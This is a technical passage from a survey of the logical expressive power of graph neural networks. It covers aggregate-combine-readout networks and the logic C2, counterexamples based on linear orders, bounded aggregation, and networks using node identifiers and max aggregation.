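Barceló and colleagues also tested whether the difference between AC and ACR networks shows up in training. In the first task, the networks had to identify the nodes satisfying "x is red, and the graph contains a blue node" in graphs with five colours. They trained on 5,000 graphs with 50 to 100 nodes and were tested on 500 graphs of the same size and 500 with 100 to 200 nodes. Half of the graphs had no blue node, and the others typically had fewer than five. Some graphs were random, and others were paths with all the blue nodes in one half and all the red nodes in the other. The experiment also included graph isomorphism networks (GINs), which, like AC networks, have no readout.

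| Network | Paths, training | Paths, larger test graphs | Random graphs, training | Random graphs, larger test graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC, 7 layers | 89.2% | 89.7% | 96.7% | 95.8% |
| GIN, 7 layers | 86.3% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| ACR, 1 layer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures are percentages of nodes classified correctly. On average, 18 of the 75 nodes in a training graph had the property, so a network that classified every node as negative would have scored 76%. AC networks did better on denser graphs. Those with seven layers reached 99.5% on graphs with twice as many edges as nodes, probably because most nodes were close enough together for local aggregation to detect the blue ones.

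The second task used nested conditions on non-neighbours. A node satisfies α₁ if it has between 8 and 10 blue non-neighbours, α₂ if between 10 and 20 of its non-neighbours satisfy α₁, and α₃ if between 10 and 30 satisfy α₂. The training graphs were dense random graphs with 40 to 50 nodes. On test graphs with 51 to 60 nodes, the accuracies were:

| Network | α₁ | α₂ | α₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC, best number of layers | 67.1% | 66.7% | 63.2% |
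| ACR, 1 layer | 100% | 72.6% | 77.3% |
| ACR, 3 layers | 100% | 83.6% | 74.8% |
| 2 layers, readout only in the last | 100% | 69.4% | 77.0% |
| Always giving the more common answer | 51% | 60% | 77% |

The last row is calculated from the share of nodes that satisfy each formula. For α₂, additional readouts clearly helped, even though one is enough in theory. For α₃, the three-layer ACR network reached 80.2% on test graphs of the training size, where about 56% of nodes satisfied the formula, so it had learned something. On the larger graphs, though, no network did noticeably better than one that always outputs no.

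Readouts did not improve performance on a benchmark of real protein interactions. The best AC network had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 97.5, compared with 95.4 for the best ACR network.

### The question left open

The construction for C2 proves only one direction of a characterisation, that ACR networks can compute every property in C2. For AC networks and GML, Barceló and colleagues also proved the converse, that every first-order property an AC network computes is in GML. They left open whether every first-order property an ACR network computes is in C2, calling this "a challenging open problem". Grohe listed the question among open problems in 2021, and at least two other groups tried to answer it.

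A positive answer seemed plausible because no ACR network can distinguish two nodes that satisfy the same C2 formulas. For each colour that colour refinement produces on a finite graph, some C2 sentence specifies the exact number of nodes with that colour. So two nodes that satisfy the same C2 formulas have the same colour after every round, and their graphs contain equally many nodes of each colour. By induction on the layers, an ACR network gives them the same vector. However, this argument uses infinitely many C2 formulas with unbounded counts, whereas a definition in C2 must be a single formula, whose counts are bounded.

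In *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Can Express Logical Classifiers Beyond the Logic C2*, Hauke and Wałęga (2026) found a first-order property that an aggregate-combine-readout (ACR) network can compute but no C2 formula can define.

### Recognising a linear order by its degrees

The simplest version of their counterexample concerns directed graphs, where networks can aggregate separately over incoming and outgoing edges. The property is that the edges form a strict linear order, with an edge from u to v whenever u comes before v. It is true either at every node of a graph or at none. Three first-order sentences define it:

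- ∀x ¬E(x, x);
- ∀x ∀y (x = y ∨ E(x, y) ∨ E(y, x));
- ∀x ∀y ∀z (E(x, y) ∧ E(y, z) → E(x, z)).

The third sentence, transitivity, uses three variables, and an ACR network can't check it directly. Hauke and Wałęga replace it with the condition that no two nodes have the same number of incoming edges.

Together with the first two sentences, this condition is enough. In a graph with n nodes and no loops, every node has between 0 and n − 1 incoming edges. If these numbers are all different, each occurs exactly once, so we can name the nodes v₀, …, v_(n−1), where v_i has i incoming edges. Since v₀ has no incoming edge, the second sentence implies that v₀ has an edge to every other node. The edge from v₀ is the only one into v₁, so v₁ must have an edge to each of v₂, …, v_(n−1). Continuing this way, we find an edge from v_i to v_j exactly when i < j.

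A network with three layers can check these conditions. The first layer computes 10^m at a node with m incoming edges. The second keeps this number and adds up the numbers at the sources of the incoming edges. On an order with four nodes, the result is:

| | First node | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming edges | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| First number | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1000 |
| Second number | 0 | 1 | 11 | 111 |

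The readout in the third layer checks that all the first numbers are different and that each second number consists of m ones. When the degrees are all different, the decimal digits of the second number show which nodes have an edge to the current one. If those digits are m ones, the edges come from the nodes with 0, 1, …, m − 1 incoming edges, as they do in a linear order.

### Why C2 can't define it

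To prove that no C2 formula defines linear orders, Hauke and Wałęga use a version of colour refinement, or the Weisfeiler-Leman test, that counts only up to a cap c. In each round, a node's new colour consists of its old colour and four multisets of the other nodes' old colours, with every multiplicity above c reduced to c. There is one multiset each for nodes that have edges both to and from the given node, only an edge to it, only an edge from it, and no edge in either direction.

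Two nodes have the same colour after ℓ rounds exactly when they satisfy the same C2 formulas with at most ℓ nested quantifiers and no count above c. Much as with the three sets above, this is because a quantifier over y can test only how edges join y to x and which formulas y satisfies on its own. The four multisets contain this information about every y other than x, up to the cap.

Suppose a C2 formula defines strict linear orders and has at most ℓ nested quantifiers and counts up to c. Let n = ℓc + 1, and take the order on 2n + 1 unlabelled nodes v₋ₙ, …, vₙ. Reversing the edge from v₋₁ to v₁ creates the cycle v₋₁ → v₀ → v₁ → v₋₁, so the new graph isn't a linear order. It remains to show that every node has the same colour in both graphs after ℓ rounds.

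For ℓ = c = 2, there are eleven nodes, v₋₅ to v₅. Their capped numbers of edges determine the colours after one round:

| Nodes | Incoming edges, up to 2 | Outgoing edges, up to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| v₋₅ | 0 | 2 |
| v₋₄ | 1 | 2 |
| v₋₃, …, v₃ | 2 | 2 |
| v₄ | 2 | 1 |
| v₅ | 2 | 0 |

The seven nodes in the middle have the same colour. Reversing the edge changes the number of edges into v₋₁ from four to five and the number out of it from six to five, but each of these numbers counts as 2.

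In the second round, v₋₃ has no incoming edge from a node with the middle colour, v₋₂ has one, and v₋₁ has two. The colours on the right split in the same way, so only v₋₁, v₀ and v₁ still share a colour. The reversed edge again makes no difference, because in both graphs v₋₁ and v₁ each have at least two edges from nodes with the middle colour and at least two edges to such nodes.

Each round separates at most c more nodes at each end from those in the middle. Before each of the ℓ rounds, enough nodes still share the middle colour that the reversal does not change any capped count. The supposed formula therefore has the same truth value in both graphs, although only one is a linear order.

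The network can distinguish the altered graph from the original because it counts edges exactly. In the altered eleven-node graph, v₋₁, v₀ and v₁ all have five incoming edges, so the degrees are no longer all different.

Hauke and Wałęga also conclude from this result that C2 with infinite conjunctions and disjunctions defines more first-order properties than ordinary C2. For each number i, a C2 sentence can express "at most one node has exactly i incoming edges". An infinite conjunction of these sentences, together with the first two conditions, defines strict linear orders. On finite graphs, infinite conjunctions and disjunctions don't let GML define any more first-order properties. Even infinitely long GML formulas are invariant under graded bisimulation, so by Otto's theorem any first-order property they define also has a finite GML formula.

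### Plain sums are enough

The network of Hauke and Wałęga relies on powers of ten and on a readout designed to compare all nodes. This left open whether an ACR network with the usual functions can also express a property that C2 cannot. Funk and Kojelis (2026) showed in *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout* that it can, using sums for aggregation and readout and ReLU for combination.

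They recognise linear orders by counting homomorphisms from the path with two directed edges. Such a homomorphism chooses nodes u, v and w, not necessarily different, with edges u → v and v → w. A graph with n nodes is a strict linear order exactly when it has

- n(n − 1)/2 edges, which is the binomial coefficient C(n, 2); and
- n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 homomorphisms from the two-edge path, which is C(n, 3).

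With three nodes, the order (a → b, b → c, a → c) and the directed cycle (a → b → c → a) both have the required three edges. The path has one homomorphism into the order, a → b → c, and three into the cycle, since it can start at any node.

The three-node case explains the result for tournaments, which are directed graphs without loops and with exactly one edge between any two nodes. Every homomorphism from the two-edge path to a tournament uses three different nodes. Any three nodes form either a linear order, which gives one homomorphism, or a cycle, which gives three. The total for n nodes is therefore C(n, 3) plus twice the number of three-node cycles. It equals C(n, 3) only if there are no such cycles, and a tournament without them is transitive.

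Harary and Moser had already proved the tournament case in 1966. The new lemma also covers graphs with loops, edges in both directions, or pairs of nodes without an edge. Its proof starts from the fact that the number of homomorphisms is

Σ_v in(v) · out(v),

where in(v) and out(v) are the numbers of edges into and out of v. This sum is smallest when the nodes with the most outgoing edges have the fewest incoming ones. The Gale–Ryser theorem, which describes the possible row and column sums of a matrix of zeros and ones, gives a lower bound that depends only on the outgoing degrees. If these aren't n − 1, n − 2, …, 0, one can reduce the bound without changing the number of edges by lowering a degree that is too large by 1 and raising one that is too small by 1. The minimum is therefore C(n, 3), and it occurs only when the outgoing degrees are n − 1, …, 0 and the incoming degrees are 0, …,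 n − 1 in the same order of nodes. Only a strict linear order has these degrees.

An ACR network can compute all four numbers in the lemma with sums. Starting from the value 1 at every node, it proceeds as follows:

- For the number of edges, sum over outgoing edges to get out(v), then add up out(v) over all nodes.
- For C(n, 2), apply the readout once to get n and again to get n², then compute (n² − n)/2.
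- For the number of homomorphisms, sum out(u) over the nodes u to which v has an edge, then add up the results over all nodes.
- For C(n, 3), apply the readout three times to get n³, then compute (n³ − 3n² + 2n)/6.

Let p be the difference between the first two numbers and q the difference between the last two. The network computes

ReLU(p) + ReLU(−p) + ReLU(q) + ReLU(−q) = |p| + |q|

and accepts if the result is at most 0. For the order with three nodes the result is 0, and for the directed cycle it is 2. The whole computation takes six layers.

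### From directed to undirected graphs

The original question was about undirected graphs. Both papers answer it by replacing every directed edge with a small undirected pattern, or gadget, whose labels show the direction.

Hauke and Wałęga replace each edge from u to w with a gadget, the path u – p – q – w. Original nodes get label 1, p gets label 2, and q gets label 3. The number of label-2 neighbours of an original node is then its number of outgoing edges in the original graph. The property to recognise is that the graph encodes a strict linear order. A first-order formula can describe the permitted gadgets, require exactly one gadget between any two original nodes, and rule out directed cycles of length three in the original graph.

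The network again represents degrees by powers of ten and passes them along the gadgets. It combines them digit by digit, writing a 1 wherever at least one of the numbers has a 1, so 100, 10 and 10 give 110. For an order with four nodes, the original nodes end up with the pairs (1000, 111), (100, 11), (10, 1) and (1, 0), and a final readout checks this pattern. No C2 formula can define the property, because capped colour refinement cannot detect the reversal of one edge in the middle of a long order, even after the replacement.

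Funk and Kojelis need a different gadget because several paths of the first kind could join the same two nodes in the same direction, which would distort the homomorphism counts. They split each node v into a source s_v and a sink t_v, and join both to an unlabelled node i_v. Sources and sinks have different labels. A directed edge from v to w becomes an undirected edge between s_v and t_w. An undirected graph has at most one edge between two nodes, so this encoding cannot duplicate a directed edge.

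If the directed graph has n nodes and m edges, the encoded graph has m + 2n edges. A homomorphism from the two-edge path to u → v → w corresponds to the path

s_u – t_v – i_v – s_v – t_w.

Funk and Kojelis adapt their network to count these paths, and prove that it recognises the encodings of strict linear orders using only sums and ReLU.

### Capping the aggregation, the readout or the degree

Several restrictions on ACR networks or their inputs restore a match with a logic:

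| Restriction | Logic | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded aggregation and bounded readout | GML with global counting | exact |
| Bounded aggregation, any readout | GML with global counting | within first-order logic |
| Any functions, on graphs of bounded degree | GML with global counting | within first-order logic |
| Bounded aggregation over neighbours and, separately, over non-neighbours | C2 | exact |

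Cuenca Grau and colleagues proved the first and last matches. For the first, the network from the section on bounded aggregation needs one new rule, which evaluates "at least c nodes satisfy φ_j" as σ(z_j − c + 1), where the readout z is a capped sum over all nodes. In the other direction, the readout increases the bound on the number of possible vectors, but the number is still finite. With one label and a cap of 1, the bound after one layer is 2 · 2⁴ = 32 instead of 8. In the comparison game, Spoiler may now pick up to c nodes from anywhere in a graph, not only from the neighbours of a pebble's node. If aggregation and readout ignore multiplicities, the matching logic is ML with an operator for "some node satisfies φ".

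These networks fall short of C2 because they can't subtract one capped count from another. For example, they can't express "x is adjacent to every other node". This is true at every node of a large complete graph and false once we remove a perfect matching. If the graph has no labels and every node still has at least as many neighbours as the cap, a network with capped aggregation and readout gives all nodes the same vector in both graphs.

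Cuenca Grau and colleagues therefore give each layer a second aggregation function, which ranges over the nodes that are neither v nor neighbours of v:

λ′(v) = COM( λ(v), AGG₁(neighbours), AGG₂(non-neighbours) ).

When both aggregation functions are bounded, these networks match C2 exactly. Capped colour refinement gives a quick proof that they can't express anything outside C2. On undirected graphs, each round records a node's own colour and the capped multisets of colours for its neighbours and non-neighbours, which is all that a layer with the same cap receives. Nodes with the same colour after L rounds therefore get the same vector after L layers. For a fixed number of labels there are finitely many colours, and a C2 formula defines each one. Cuenca Grau and colleagues instead prove this with a game that uses two pebbles per graph. If the aggregation functions don't depend on multiplicities,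 the networks match two-variable first-order logic without counting quantifiers.

They also ask for which classes of networks the first-order properties are exactly those that bounded networks can compute. ACR networks are not such a class, since bounded networks can only compute properties expressible in C2 and can't recognise encoded linear orders.

### Exact counts without exact degrees

A readout without a cap can test whether the number of red nodes is even, which no first-order formula can express. Funk and Kojelis prove that if the aggregation over neighbours is bounded, any first-order property that a network with such a readout computes can still be expressed in GML with global counting.

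In the proof, two nodes have the same type if Duplicator can survive L rounds of the game in which Spoiler picks at most c neighbours at a time. The output of a network with L layers and c-bounded aggregation depends only on the node's type and the number of nodes of each type in the graph. The proof must show that if a first-order formula with q nested quantifiers defines the same property, the property can't depend on differences between these numbers above some threshold.

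Proofs of this kind usually add nodes to a graph until its structure becomes regular, but here that would change the readout. Funk and Kojelis change only the edges. Suppose that w and w′ are indistinguishable in L − 1 rounds. One can then

- replace an edge from v to w by an edge from v to w′, if there wasn't one already; or
- add an edge from v to w′, if v already has edges to c nodes indistinguishable from w′ in this sense.

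Neither change affects any capped count, so the network's answers stay the same. If two graphs have the same number of nodes of each type, counting only up to q + c − 1, then enough such changes make them so regular that no formula with q nested quantifiers can distinguish the corresponding nodes. The original formula therefore depends on these numbers only up to q + c − 1, so GML with global counting can express it.

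The result for bounded degree follows because, if every node has at most c neighbours, no vector can occur more than c times among them, so every aggregation function behaves as if it were c-bounded. Funk and Kojelis note that many practical datasets, such as molecules and road networks, have bounded degree. In the linear orders in the counterexamples, however, the degrees grow with the number of nodes.

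On graphs of bounded degree, C2 is also no more expressive than GML with global counting. For instance, if x has d neighbours, then "x has exactly k non-neighbours", not counting x itself, means that the graph has k + d + 1 nodes. Since d is bounded, a finite disjunction over its possible values expresses this property.

### Mean readouts and graph transformers

Graph transformers obtain global information through self-attention, in which each node takes a weighted average of the vectors of all nodes, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. According to Funk and Kojelis, Ahvonen and colleagues proved in 2026 that, within first-order logic, graph transformers and GNNs with mean readout have the same expressive power as GML with an operator for "some node satisfies φ". To express the operator ◇≥k for neighbours, the layers must also aggregate along edges, since attention to all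 nodes doesn't depend on the edges.

Networks with an averaging global readout can't count nodes across the whole graph, for the same reason that networks that average over neighbours can't count neighbours. Two separate copies of a graph give the same average as one, because every node keeps its neighbourhood and every vector appears twice as often. Attention weights add up to 1, so a weighted average doesn't change either. These networks therefore can't compute "at least two nodes are red". They also can't recognise strict linear orders, because two separate copies of a linear order don't form a linear order.

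No known logic matches ACR networks without any of these restrictions, even for first-order properties alone. C2 is a lower bound, and FO+C is an upper bound for networks with sum readouts. Funk and Kojelis suggest studying an intermediate case, in which the sum over neighbours is unbounded but the readout sum is capped.

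## Networks that take maxima over nodes with unique identifiers

The networks in the earlier sections start from labels alone. In many applications, each node also carries numbers that no other node shares. In geometric graph learning, these are usually the node's coordinates in space. Engineers also add identifiers, such as random numbers or positional encodings, which describe a node's place in the graph and often come from eigenvectors of a matrix. According to Grohe, networks with random initial vectors can express all invariant functions on graphs. Two runs of such a network on the same graph may give different answers, but isomorphic graphs give the same probability distribution over answers.

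Ideally, a network's answer wouldn't depend on the random identifiers. In *Towards Invariance to Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues measured how close trained networks come to this. They trained three common architectures on a citation network and three collections of molecules, drawing new identifiers throughout training. For each input, they then drew identifiers 10,000 more times and scored the network by how often it gave its most frequent answer. A fully invariant network scores 1, and the lowest possible score on a yes-or-no question is 0.5. The average scores on test data ranged from 0.51 to 0.97, and most scores fell during training. Random identifiers also lowered the average test performance in all twelve combinations of architecture and dataset.

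Bechler-Speicher and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that penalizes the squared distance between the final vectors a network computes for two random assignments of identifiers. Compared with random identifiers alone, this raised invariance and performance on the test data in all twelve cases. In seven of them, performance was also better than without identifiers.

They also prove that identifiers add no expressive power if the output of every layer has to be independent of them. Identifiers can add power if only the last layer has to meet this requirement. For example, a three-layer network can detect triangles by passing identifiers along the edges and checking at the end whether a node's own identifier has come back to it. The result is the same whichever identifiers the nodes have.

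### Keys and acceptance policies

*How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?*, by Soeteman, Benedikt, Grohe and ten Cate, studies which node classifiers networks can compute when nodes have unique identifiers. A keyed graph is a labelled graph in which each node has a distinct real number as its key. The network receives this key as an extra entry in the node's initial vector. A network is key-invariant if, for every pointed graph, it gives the same answer for every choice of distinct keys. The numbers inside the network may still change with the keys.

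Coordinates are composite keys, made up of several numbers. Upper bounds on what key-invariant networks can express also hold when the keys are composite, because a network for composite keys can run on single keys if each key k is entered as the tuple (k, …, k).

A network outputs a real number, so one also has to specify an acceptance policy:

| Policy | Accepts if the output is | Rejects if the output is |
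|---|---|---|
| yes-open | greater than 0 | at most 0 |
| no zero output | greater than 0 | less than 0 |
| gap | at least 1 | at most 0 |
| yes-closed | at least 0 | less than 0 |

Under the second and third policies, the network must never produce an output outside the two ranges. Max networks without keys can express every ML formula under any of these policies, since they can compute each one with outputs of exactly 1 and 0. With keys, outputs can come arbitrarily close to 0, so the choice of policy matters. The results below use the yes-open policy unless stated otherwise.

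### Telling one neighbour from two

Without keys, max networks compute exactly the classifiers of ML, so they can't distinguish one neighbour from two with the same label. With keys, a single layer can do so by subtracting the smallest key among a node's neighbours from the largest. The difference is 0 for one neighbour and positive for two. The layer can compute the smallest key using a maximum, since min(x, y) = −max(−x, −y). The maximum over no neighbours is 0 by convention.

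| Keys of the neighbours | Largest minus smallest | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | no |
| 4.2 | 0 | no |
| 4.2, 4.3 | 0.1 | yes |
| −7, 4.2, 4.3 | 11.3 | yes |

The output is positive exactly when the node has at least two neighbours. The network is therefore key-invariant and computes ◇≥2 ⊤, where ⊤ is true at every node.

A network can evaluate larger formulas containing this test with much the same encoding as for continuous mean networks, where any positive number represents "true". Here "false" may be 0 or negative, so if x and y are the values of φ and ψ, the value of φ ∨ ψ is ReLU(x) + ReLU(y). The value of φ ∧ ψ is still the smaller of x and y, and the value of ◇φ is the maximum of φ's values at the neighbours instead of their mean. As before, the encoding allows negation only inside ML formulas, for which the network can output exactly 1 or 0.

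These rules lead to weakly graded modal logic (WGML), which has two versions. The formulas of WGML(⊤) are built from ML formulas and ◇≥2 ⊤ using ∧, ∨ and ◇. WGML(modal) also allows ◇≥2 χ for any ML formula χ. In both versions, negation may occur only inside the ML formulas. For example, ◇(p ∧ ◇≥2 ⊤) belongs to WGML(⊤), whereas ◇≥2 p belongs only to WGML(modal).

How much more a key-invariant network can express depends on its combination functions:

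| Combination functions | Can express | Cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| any, without keys | exactly ML | ◇≥2 ⊤ |
| ReLU | all of WGML(⊤) | ◇≥2 p |
| ReLU and sigmoid | all of WGML(modal) | "exactly one p-neighbour" |
| semilinear | all of LDDL, every connected isomorphism type | "an even number of neighbours" |

A semilinear function consists of finitely many linear pieces and may jump between them. LDDL is a dynamic logic, defined below. ReLU networks are strictly more expressive than ML, and either adding the sigmoid or allowing all semilinear functions makes them strictly more expressive still. Semilinear networks can compute some classifiers that no continuous network can. Soeteman and colleagues leave open whether every key-invariant max network has a semilinear equivalent. The last entry in the table holds because order-invariant first-order logic is an upper bound for max networks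 with arbitrary combination functions.

### Picking out the labelled neighbours

To compute ◇≥2 p, a network has to compare the keys of the neighbours labelled p and ignore the rest. A ReLU network can't ensure this by having labelled nodes send their key plus 100 while other nodes send just their key, because an unlabelled neighbour whose key is more than 100 above all the others would still determine the maximum.

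A larger bonus or additional layers don't help. Let f(k, y) be a function of a key k and a label y, which is 0 or 1, built from weighted sums and ReLU. For all sufficiently large k, it has the form

f(k, y) = a · k + b_y,

with the same slope a for both labels. Weighted sums preserve this form. ReLU eventually leaves the value unchanged if a > 0 and replaces it by 0 if a < 0. If a = 0, the result is a constant that may depend on y. The label can therefore shift the value by a constant, but it can't switch the key on or off.

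For a given network, Soeteman and colleagues construct two nodes, u and v. Node u has two p-neighbours and many unlabelled ones. The neighbours of v have the same labels and keys, except that one of the p-neighbours, u₀, is missing. All these keys are large. If a combination function has positive slope, some unlabelled neighbour has a key far enough above u₀'s to send a value at least as large as u₀'s. If the slope is negative, some unlabelled neighbour with a key far enough below u₀'s does the same. If the slope is 0, the other p-neighbour sends the same value as u₀. Removing u₀ therefore never changes a maximum, so the network gives the same answer at u and v, although only u satisfies ◇≥2 p.

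The sigmoid, written s below, solves the problem by mapping all keys into the interval between 0 and 1 while keeping them distinct. The network can then use values outside this interval's interior for unlabelled nodes. Each node sends two numbers, one for finding the largest key among the p-neighbours and the other for finding the smallest:

| Neighbour | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
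| labelled p | s(k) | −s(k) |
| not labelled p | 0 | −1 |

ReLU can compute both numbers, as ReLU(s(k) − 1 + p) and ReLU(p − s(k)) − 1. The network adds the two maxima. If the p-neighbours have the values 0.3 and 0.8 after the sigmoid, the result is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. With a single p-neighbour, the two maxima cancel to 0. With none, the result is −1, or 0 if the node has no neighbours. If the keys were known to lie between 0 and 1 from the start, ReLU alone would be enough.

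If the network takes each maximum several times in succession, it can also test whether at least two different p-nodes are reachable in exactly r steps. Even sum networks can't do this in general without keys. A counterexample uses a cycle of four nodes, one of them labelled p, and a cycle of eight in which two opposite nodes are labelled p. The node opposite p in the first cycle and a node halfway between the two p-nodes in the second have the same colour after every round of colour refinement. But two steps lead to one p-node in the first cycle, by two different routes, and to two p-nodes in the second.

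If the step function is added to ReLU instead of the sigmoid, the network can compute "at most one neighbour" as 1 − step(largest key − smallest key), but it still can't express ◇≥2 p, since the argument about slopes also works with steps. With the sigmoid, the network can express ◇≥2 p, but it can't express "at most one neighbour", because all its combination functions are continuous.

### What continuous functions rule out

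The limit for continuous functions involves functional bisimulations. A functional bisimulation from (G, u) to (H, v) is a bisimulation that is also a function h from the nodes of G to the nodes of H. It maps u to v and preserves labels and edges, and every neighbour of h(x) is the image of some neighbour of x. Several neighbours of x may have the same image.

If such a function exists and a key-invariant max network with continuous combination functions accepts (H, v), then the network also accepts (G, u). To prove this, we choose distinct keys for the nodes of H and give every node x of G the key of h(x). Some nodes of G may now share a key, so this may not be a keyed graph, but the network can still run on it. Each node of G gets the same vector as its image, because the neighbours of both send the same set of vectors and the maximum ignores repetitions. The output at u is therefore some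 number z > 0.

The keys of G can now be changed slightly to make them all different. By continuity, the output at u stays positive if the changes are small enough. The network therefore accepts u for one choice of distinct keys, and by key-invariance for every choice. Soeteman and colleagues state the result for the complement, the class of pointed graphs that the network rejects. If (G, u) is in the complement and a functional bisimulation maps it onto (H, v), then (H, v) is also in the complement.

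For example, a node with two leaves folds onto one end of a single edge. A network that accepts that end must therefore accept the node with two leaves, so it can't express "at most one neighbour". The same argument with labelled leaves shows that it can't express "exactly one p-neighbour". Since continuous networks can express "at least two neighbours", the classifiers they compute are not closed under negation.

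These networks also cannot perform the triangle test of Bechler-Speicher and colleagues. A six-node cycle folds onto a triangle if each pair of opposite nodes goes to the same corner, so a continuous max network that accepts the nodes of a triangle also accepts those of the cycle.

More generally, we can enlarge any connected graph with at least two nodes by adding a copy of the distinguished node with the same label and neighbours. The larger graph folds onto the original, so a continuous network can't accept the original and reject the larger one. The only connected graph that such a network can recognise up to isomorphism is therefore a single isolated node with given labels.

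Multiplying the output by −1 turns a yes-open network into a yes-closed network for the complement, so all these results hold under the yes-closed policy with yes and no exchanged. For example, continuous networks under that policy can express "at most one neighbour" but not "at least two".

### Forbidding the output 0

The test for two neighbours outputs 0 at every node with at most one neighbour. If the network is not allowed to output 0, key-invariant max networks with continuous combination functions again compute exactly the classifiers definable in ML, so keys add no expressive power.

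Multiplying the output of such a network by −1 gives a yes-open network for the complement. The previous argument applies to both networks, so if (G, u) folds onto (H, v), the original network gives the same answer on (G, u) and (H, v).

This result extends from functional bisimulations to all bisimulations. Let Z be any bisimulation between G and H that contains the pair (u, v). Let K be the graph whose nodes are the pairs in Z, with an edge between (x, y) and (x′, y′) whenever x is a neighbour of x′ in G and y is a neighbour of y′ in H. Each pair has the labels that its two members share. The maps from each pair to its first member in G and to its second member in H are both functional bisimulations, because the definition of a bisimulation ensures that every neighbour has a counterpart. The network therefore gives the same answer at u, at (u, v) and at v.

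For example, pairing every node of an unlabelled triangle with both ends of a single edge gives a bisimulation. The graph K is a six-node cycle, which folds onto both the triangle and the edge. A continuous key-invariant network that never outputs 0 can't distinguish between any of the nodes in these three graphs.

The classifier is thus invariant under bisimulation, and it depends only on nodes within a fixed distance, set by the number of layers. Every classifier with these two properties can be defined by an ML formula. Unraveling a graph up to that distance and attaching copies of the original graph to the leaves doesn't change the classifier's output. This reduces the question to trees of bounded height, for which finitely many ML formulas describe all the cases.

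The same restriction applies to the gap policy, since subtracting 1/2 from the output gives a network that never outputs 0.

### Dynamic logic for semilinear networks

All semilinear functions can be built from weighted sums with rational coefficients and the function

ifPos(x, y, z) = y if x > 0, and z otherwise.

With ifPos(p, k, 0), a node can send its key k if it has the label p and 0 if it doesn't. The slope in k then depends on the label, which is impossible with ReLU and step functions. Such combination functions are powerful enough to express a logic that describes ways of moving through the graph.

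LDDL, short for Local-Determinism Dynamic Logic, has formulas and programs. A formula is true or false at a node, while a program relates each node to those that it can reach. The programs are:

| Program | Moves it allows |
|---|---|
| step | from a node to any neighbour |
| test(φ) | staying at a node that satisfies φ |
| π₁; π₂ | π₁ followed by π₂ |
| π₁ ∪ π₂ | either π₁ or π₂ |

Formulas combine labels and ⊤ using Boolean connectives and three operators for each program π. The formula ⟨π⟩φ means that π can reach some node satisfying φ, [π]φ that all nodes it can reach satisfy φ, and ⟨π⟩⁼¹φ that it can reach exactly one node satisfying φ. The last operator counts each node once, however many routes lead to it. For example, ⟨step; step⟩⁼¹ p distinguishes the starting nodes in the cycles of four and eight above. LDDL allows negation everywhere, so it can also express ◇≥2 p as ⟨step⟩p ∧ ¬⟨step⟩⁼¹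 p.

The translation into a network uses the same idea as the opening example. For each program π, the network computes whether π can reach any node and, if so, the smallest and largest keys of the nodes it can reach. If the two keys are equal, π can reach exactly one node.

To find the largest key for "step; π", a node u takes the maximum of the values its neighbours have already computed for π. If π reaches nothing from some neighbour w, then w must still send a number, and no fixed number is smaller than all possible keys. So w sends the smallest of the "largest key" values stored at nodes two steps away from it. Since edges have no direction, every neighbour of u is two steps from w, by way of u. The number w sends is therefore no larger than the value of any neighbour from which π does reach something, so it can't change the maximum. The smallest key is computed the same way, with minimum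 and maximum swapped.

Suppose u has two neighbours, v and w, and u is their only neighbour. Node v is labelled p and has key −5, while w is not labelled p. For the program "step; test(p)", v stores −5 and w stores the default value 0. If w sent this 0, the maximum at u would be 0 instead of −5, the largest key of a p-neighbour. The nodes two steps from w are v and w itself, so w sends min(−5, 0) = −5, and the maximum at u is −5. The smallest key is also −5, so the network correctly determines that u has exactly one p-neighbour.

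### Recognising a graph up to isomorphism

For any connected pointed graph (G, u), there is a key-invariant semilinear max network that accepts (G, u) and rejects every connected pointed graph not isomorphic to it. In particular, one such network recognises a triangle, which no AC network without keys can do.

Let N be the number of nodes of G. The network first finds the keys in descending order. In each of N rounds, it spreads the largest remaining key by repeatedly taking maxima up to distance 2N, then removes that key. Any two nodes within distance N of the distinguished node are at most 2N steps apart, so each round removes at most one key from this part of the graph. The graph has exactly N nodes if every round removes a key there and none is left at the end.

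The network then tries all N! ways of matching the nodes of G with the sorted keys. For each matching, every node checks that it has the right labels and that the right keys occur among its neighbours. The network accepts if some matching passes all the checks and matches u with the distinguished node. The order of the keys only affects which matching succeeds, so the result doesn't depend on it. A graph with ten nodes already has 3,628,800 matchings, so the construction is of theoretical interest only.

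### Testing whether a network is key-invariant

No algorithm can decide for every semilinear max network whether it is key-invariant. Soeteman and colleagues derive this from the fact that no algorithm can decide whether an LDDL formula is true at some node of some finite graph.

Soeteman and colleagues prove this by encoding a tiling problem, which asks whether finitely many types of square tile can cover an infinite grid in a repeating pattern, given rules for which types may lie next to or above each other. No algorithm solves this problem in general. In the encoding, nodes represent grid points, and their labels give the tile type. Paths through two specially labelled nodes lead from each point to the next one on the right, and paths with different labels lead to the next one above. The path labels are needed because the edges have no direction.

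An LDDL formula can require that every point has suitable tiles to its right and above it. It can also require that moving right and then up leads to the same node as moving up and then right, by stating that the union of the two programs reaches exactly one node. One extra node is adjacent to all the others, so a formula evaluated there can impose these conditions on every point in one step. Since the graph is finite, a path through the encoded grid eventually returns to earlier nodes, which yields a repeating tiling. Conversely, any repeating tiling gives a finite graph that satisfies the formula.

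The result transfers to networks through a change to the semilinear network of an LDDL formula φ. The original network outputs 1 or 0, and the modified one accepts a node exactly when φ is true there and the node's key is positive. If φ is never true, the modified network always rejects, so it is key-invariant. If φ is true at some node, the modified network accepts that node when its key is positive and rejects it when its key is negative, so it isn't key-invariant. An algorithm that decides key-invariance would therefore also decide whether φ is satisfiable. It is still open whether key-invariance is decidable for max networks that use only ReLU.

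## Translating max-aggregation networks into active-domain formulas

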